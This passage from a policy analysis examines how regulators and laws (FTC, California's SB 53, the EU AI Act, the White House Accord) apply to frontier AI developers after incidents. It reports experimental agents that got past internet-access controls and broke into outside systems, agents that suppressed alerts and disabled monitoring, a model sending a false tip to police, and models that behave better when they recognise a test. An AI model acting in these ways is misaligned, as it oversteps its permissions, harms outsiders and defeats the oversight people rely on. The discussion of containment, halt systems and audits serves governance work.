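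Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs that nobody can alter, showing who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the company enforced. The inference is sensible, but Ferguson was speaking at an event and the FTC has adopted no such rule. Deployers would benefit from logging the name of the person who authorised each task, because a log that starts with the agent's first action cannot show whether an employee asked for the harmful result.

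### What the developers changed

OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August that its experimental models had got past the controls on internet access. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring. Earlier that month it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives a longer list of measures. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to test the containment continually. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are written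 arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It reviews each model before staff use it and again before release.

The July attack averaged about five actions a minute, so about three more would have occurred in the 35 seconds after someone used the halt system. But OpenAI did not know about the attack for days, and thousands of actions occurred in that time. A developer that tests such a system should therefore time the whole interval from the first forbidden action to the last.

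On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The evaluators' value will depend on whether they can see the raw logs. An evaluator who reads only OpenAI's summaries would do no better than the assessor who relied on Google's own answers.

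Anthropic reported on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

No authority appears to have credited any of these measures. California sued more than six weeks after the second pause ended and still describes OpenAI's testing as a danger to the public. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a request from 15 states that was stricter than the pauses. The states asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe. OpenAI instead decided for itself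 when to resume.

This does not show that the measures are inadequate. The UK's ICO accepted Snap's risk assessment after reading it in full, and New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner monitored Foodstuffs' trial before clearing it. California says its office has seen nothing comparable from OpenAI. The natural document for OpenAI to hand over would be a safety case, along with the test results that support it and the log of every halt.

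### Comparison with older cases

Most of California's allegations have a counterpart in an earlier case.

| Alleged against OpenAI | Closest older case | Status of the older case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurances of robust monitoring were misleading | IntelliVision's claim of "zero bias" | Allegation, settled | Error rates can disprove "zero bias", but "robust" has no agreed measure |
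| OpenAI did not follow its own framework | Rite Aid's image rules and Earnest's unused certificates | Allegations, settled | OpenAI published its framework, so breaking it may also deceive the public |
| Staff ignored or missed warning signs | Rite Aid's thousands of implausible alerts | Allegation, settled | Rite Aid's system harmed its own shoppers, while OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders |
| Experimental systems endangered the public | Cruise's driverless car | California suspended its permits | Cruise needed a permit that the state could suspend |
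| The public heard about a third of the incidents | Cruise's incomplete crash reports | Cruise admitted a criminal charge | Cruise filed a false report with a federal regulator, while OpenAI allegedly left incidents out of its public disclosures |
| Investigators received redacted and partial records | Snap's early risk assessments | The ICO refused redacted copies and later closed the case | Snap went on to produce an assessment that the ICO accepted |

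The comparison with Rite Aid does not hold for testing. The FTC faulted Rite Aid for testing too little and ordered tests that closely replicate real use, whereas California faults OpenAI for how it ran its tests. A more realistic test of a face-matching camera is simply better, but a more realistic test of an agent that can break into computers is also more dangerous to outsiders.

Cutting off the live internet during a test protects outsiders but makes the results less reliable. A developer can copy the websites and services that an agent would use into a closed network, but the agent may behave differently there. The developer should therefore record in its file how the copy differs from the real internet, which behaviours the test could have missed, and who will watch for them after release.

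## Applying these standards to more capable AI

Five controls recur in the cases: testing under real conditions, a rule for when to stop, outcome logs, independent assessment and accurate public claims. In the older cases, most of the controls applied to systems that did one job, made frequent small mistakes and worked the same way in a test as in a shop. A frontier model can attempt almost anything a user asks, may cause rare but severe harm, and can sometimes recognise a test. Applying the controls to such models weakens testing the most and accurate public claims the least.

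### Testing when harm is rare and severe

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle customers' payments, and its greatest fear is that the agent will empty an account. It tests the agent on 10,000 realistic tasks, and the agent empties no accounts. By the 3/*n* rule, the bank can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But if the agent will handle a million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would empty almost 300 accounts a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 trials are too few to show that.

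If the bank would accept one emptied account a year, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 365 million. Showing that would take about 1.1 billion trials without a failure, which equals three years of normal use. For any harm, a company has to test through three times the period in which it would accept one incident. If people would accept a harm once a century, the company has to simulate 300 years of use.

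Adding separate barriers reduces risk more than running extra trials. Suppose another program blocks suspicious payments, and it blocks all 1,000 fraudulent payments that testers plant. Its miss rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the agent and the blocker fail independently, fewer than one task in a million, or about one a day, ends in an emptied account. If the bank also lets only one task in 100 move money at all, the upper bound falls to about three emptied accounts a year.

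That multiplication is wrong if whatever makes the agent fail also makes the blocker fail. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The bank therefore has to test the two together, with testers who tell the agent to get past the blocker.

The FTC could order Rite Aid to "materially replicate" real conditions in testing because the system only compared faces at a shop entrance. Nobody can replicate every use of a general model, but a deployer can replicate the uses it permits and block the rest until it has tested them. For example, the bank's agent might pay existing payees from the first day but add new ones only after a separate round of trials.

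### When a model recognises the test

Studies from 2025 and 2026, some by the models' developers, found that leading models often recognise when they are being evaluated and sometimes mention this in their reasoning. In some experiments, they misbehaved less when they recognised the evaluation.

This undermines the arithmetic. If the bank's agent recognises 8,000 of the 10,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 2,000 give information about real use, and the limit they support is 15 in 10,000, not 3. If the agent recognises every trial, the clean result gives no information about real use. The bank would not know how many trials the agent had recognised, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

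Volkswagen's diesel cars are an older example of a product that behaved better under test. Their software switched to a cleaner mode in the laboratory, and the company was caught in 2015 after researchers measured exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. But a company can check for the problem in a similar way, by comparing how often a minor, frequent fault occurs in tests and in live use. To use invented figures, if an agent ignores an instruction in 0.1 percent of trials and 1 percent of real tasks, the trials are a poor guide to its rarer and worse faults too.

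A developer can also build its trials from recorded real tasks, which are harder to tell apart from live work. Telling the model that it is in a simulation is risky, because an agent that believes every target is fake has less reason to hold back. The consultant Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that Anthropic's prompt in one set of evaluations told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and three models got into the real systems of three organisations. Nobody has shown that the prompt caused this.

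### Stopping, logging, assessing and claiming

Rite Aid had to stop using a system if its wrong outputs put people at risk. When the possible harm is severe, a company cannot wait for a wrong output, so its stopping rule has to respond to earlier warning signs, such as an agent trying a forbidden address or editing its own log. Rite Aid's two-error rule for watchlist images suggests ending a run after two attempts to leave the test environment and having a named person decide whether it may resume. Stopping a general model entirely would cut off users who did nothing wrong, so a deployer will usually do better to withdraw one permission at a time.

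Outcome logs depend on someone seeing the outcome. A shop employee could tell within a minute that an alert was wrong, but the victim of an agent may never notice. According to Brinsa, the earliest Anthropic incidents dated from April, and the company found them in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review its own transcripts. The log was complete, but nobody had searched it for such incidents in those three months. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing.

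Independent assessment probably works better for frontier models than for shop cameras, because an outside evaluator can look for problems a developer would rather not find, including signs that the model recognises its tests. The evaluator needs access to both the model and the raw logs, and must repeat the assessment for each new version.

The requirement that public claims be accurate carries over most easily to more capable AI. A claim that a company monitors every test run is about the company's own conduct, however capable its models become. But no feasible number of trials could support a claim that a model will not cause a rare catastrophe. A developer could instead defend a narrower statement that describes its evidence: "In 10,000 payment tasks the agent emptied no accounts. In 12 percent of them its reasoning mentioned that this might be a test."

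### What the new rules demand

Since 2025, lawmakers have written duties specifically for frontier developers, some of which resemble terms that regulators had imposed on ordinary companies.

| Rule | Binding? | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | California Attorney General | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
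| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, once in force | New York Attorney General | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Yes | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
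| EU code of practice for those models | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance | The Commission checks whether signatories follow it | Published in July 2025 | None of its own |
| White House Accord | No | Nobody directly | Deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths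 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large frontier developer to break its own framework, so the developer can't argue, as Rite Aid could have about its image policy, that ignoring an internal policy is not in itself unlawful. If OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also its framework under SB 53, California has a second way to charge the company with not following it.

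SB 53 is weaker on outside checks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An earlier draft included a section on independent third-party audits, according to an analysis published by Stanford Law School (2025), but the enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, though they must keep the full versions for five years. An investigator is unlikely to accept only the published version, as Snap found.

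The law's reporting duty also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of such an incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the rules and that OpenAI disclosed it unprompted.

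OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, since submitting a web form doesn't bypass any security.

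After amendments that the governor negotiated, New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU goes further than either state. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by simulated attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The code of practice is more specific, calling for outside evaluators in most cases and reports of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Unlike the state laws, it also asks signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives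 its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

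The companies have since agreed on dates. Each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the auditor requirement in December by signing a contract. Rite Aid's order was stricter because it required the tests themselves at least once a year.

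The EU's rules are the only new ones that give an authority the kind of access regulators had in the Snap and Foodstuffs cases. SB 53 produces only summaries, and the Accord has so far produced only deadlines.

### Can the FTC police a voluntary pledge?

Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can enforce the Accord, and Section 5 partly supports this. A public promise is a representation, and a customer choosing an AI supplier for a hospital could well consider outside audits material. The FTC could easily pursue a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor, or one that advertised compliance with the Accord while ignoring it.

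The pledge itself is harder to enforce. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January, and a company that tries and fails has arguably kept that promise. A company could also openly withdraw from the Accord, after which nobody could reasonably rely on its pledge. The FTC can punish a false statement about an audit, but Section 5 does not oblige a company to continue a voluntary audit programme indefinitely.

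The White House has not assigned anyone to enforce the commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it announced no enforcement mechanism, and that President Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. He did not name the FTC, whose chairman, Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. Ferguson therefore knows exactly what they promised, but a case against a signatory would expose the weakness of an arrangement he helped to run. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public the day after the signing, so signing at least did not make companies immune from investigation.

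### How case-by-case enforcement could set the standard of care

The standard of care is the level of caution that the law expects of a reasonable company. In 2014 the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements had come to work much like judge-made law. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. General laws such as Section 5 require acceptable conduct without listing the steps.
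2. When an authority faults, requires or credits a practice, other companies learn what it considers acceptable.
3. Companies act on this because adopting the practice costs less than becoming the next case.
4. Once careful companies have adopted a practice, authorities and courts can treat its absence as carelessness.
5. The practices concern evidence and records, not a particular technology, so they apply to more capable AI as well.

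Few people dispute the first premise. The second is true as far as settlements can show. The evidence for the third is indirect, because nobody has measured how many companies change what they do after a case. Law firms do send clients a checklist after almost every case, and Holyoak complained in her Rytr dissent that companies adjust to settlements no court has tested.

The fourth premise has good support. According to SB 53, major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" before the legislature made them compulsory. Courts can also require more than industry custom. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt available precautions. A court could likewise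 reject an AI developer's defense that its competitors' monitoring is equally weak.

The fifth premise is the weakest. It holds for public claims and, with more effort, for logs and outside assessment. It fails for testing, the control the FTC wrote most about, because the kind of test that shows whether a camera works cannot show whether an agent will cause a rare disaster. Enforcement can therefore establish that a developer must keep its promises, search its logs and contain its experiments, but it is much less able to establish how safe a system must be.

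### Objections and alternatives

Enforcement usually comes after the harm. California, for example, sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Authorities can act on near misses, and Section 5 also covers likely injury, but the FTC may not use that power early. Zweifel-Keegan describes Ferguson as sceptical of applying consumer law to advanced AI before anyone has demonstrated harm, and the agency became much more assertive only after the Hugging Face attack.

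Licensing requires a company to satisfy an authority before it deploys. Because Cruise needed a permit, California could take its driverless cars off the road 22 days after the crash. The US has no similar requirement for frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but the government cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

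A licensing authority would face the same statistical problem as the bank, so it could not reasonably demand proof that a model will never cause a disaster. It could demand proof of containment, barriers tested together and a staged release. Licensing may also favour established companies that can afford the process. Ferguson has cautioned against listening only to incumbents about how they want the government to regulate them, and his caution also applies to OpenAI's proposed amendments.

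Waldman's worry about paper compliance is more pressing under SB 53 than in the older cases. The law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will want the framework to promise little. SB 53 limits this by requiring the developer to publish a justification for every material change. A developer therefore cannot quietly weaken its promises, but it can start with weak ones.

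Audits could correct this if the auditor checks the systems as well as the documents. The Accord's auditors will work for the companies they examine, as Google's assessor did. An audit rule for frontier AI could let an authority approve the auditors, as the FTC's later data security orders do, and require the auditors to review raw logs and report failures directly to the authority.

The objection about politics has the most evidence. Within two years the FTC set aside the Rytr order, stopped bringing disparate impact cases and then opened an investigation into the leading AI developers. A company that planned around the agency's 2024 priorities would have misjudged both the pullback and the investigation. Having several enforcers reduces the effect of each change, and statutes last longer than an agency's priorities. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Duball notes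 that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules.

Agencies built for consumer fraud may also lack the staff to judge a frontier model. Trump made a similar point when he told reporters that it was hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But an authority can catch a developer ignoring its own warnings without matching its expertise. Reviewing Cruise's chat messages and Rite Aid's alert records took more patience than technical skill. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the Attorney General. If a worker shows that such a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These insiders can supply some of the expertise that agencies lack, but only about problems they have noticed.

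Private liability does not depend on an agency's budget or politics. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants strong liability along with regulation and changes to the race between developers. Plaintiffs in a class action over Hugging Face already accuse OpenAI of violating a California computer access law and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a defence. Plaintiffs in another suit want to halt further development at five companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

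Liability works well for harms that are moderate and visible. An organisation that never notices an intrusion will not sue, as the Anthropic incidents suggest. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of paying them would deter it less than the harm warrants. Compulsory insurance would help with harms up to the insured amount and give insurers a reason to inspect the developer's controls.

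California can collect at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, which is 0.005 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. Delaying a launch by a month to add a safeguard could easily cost the developer more than California's maximum, so an SB 53 penalty alone is unlikely to persuade it to wait.
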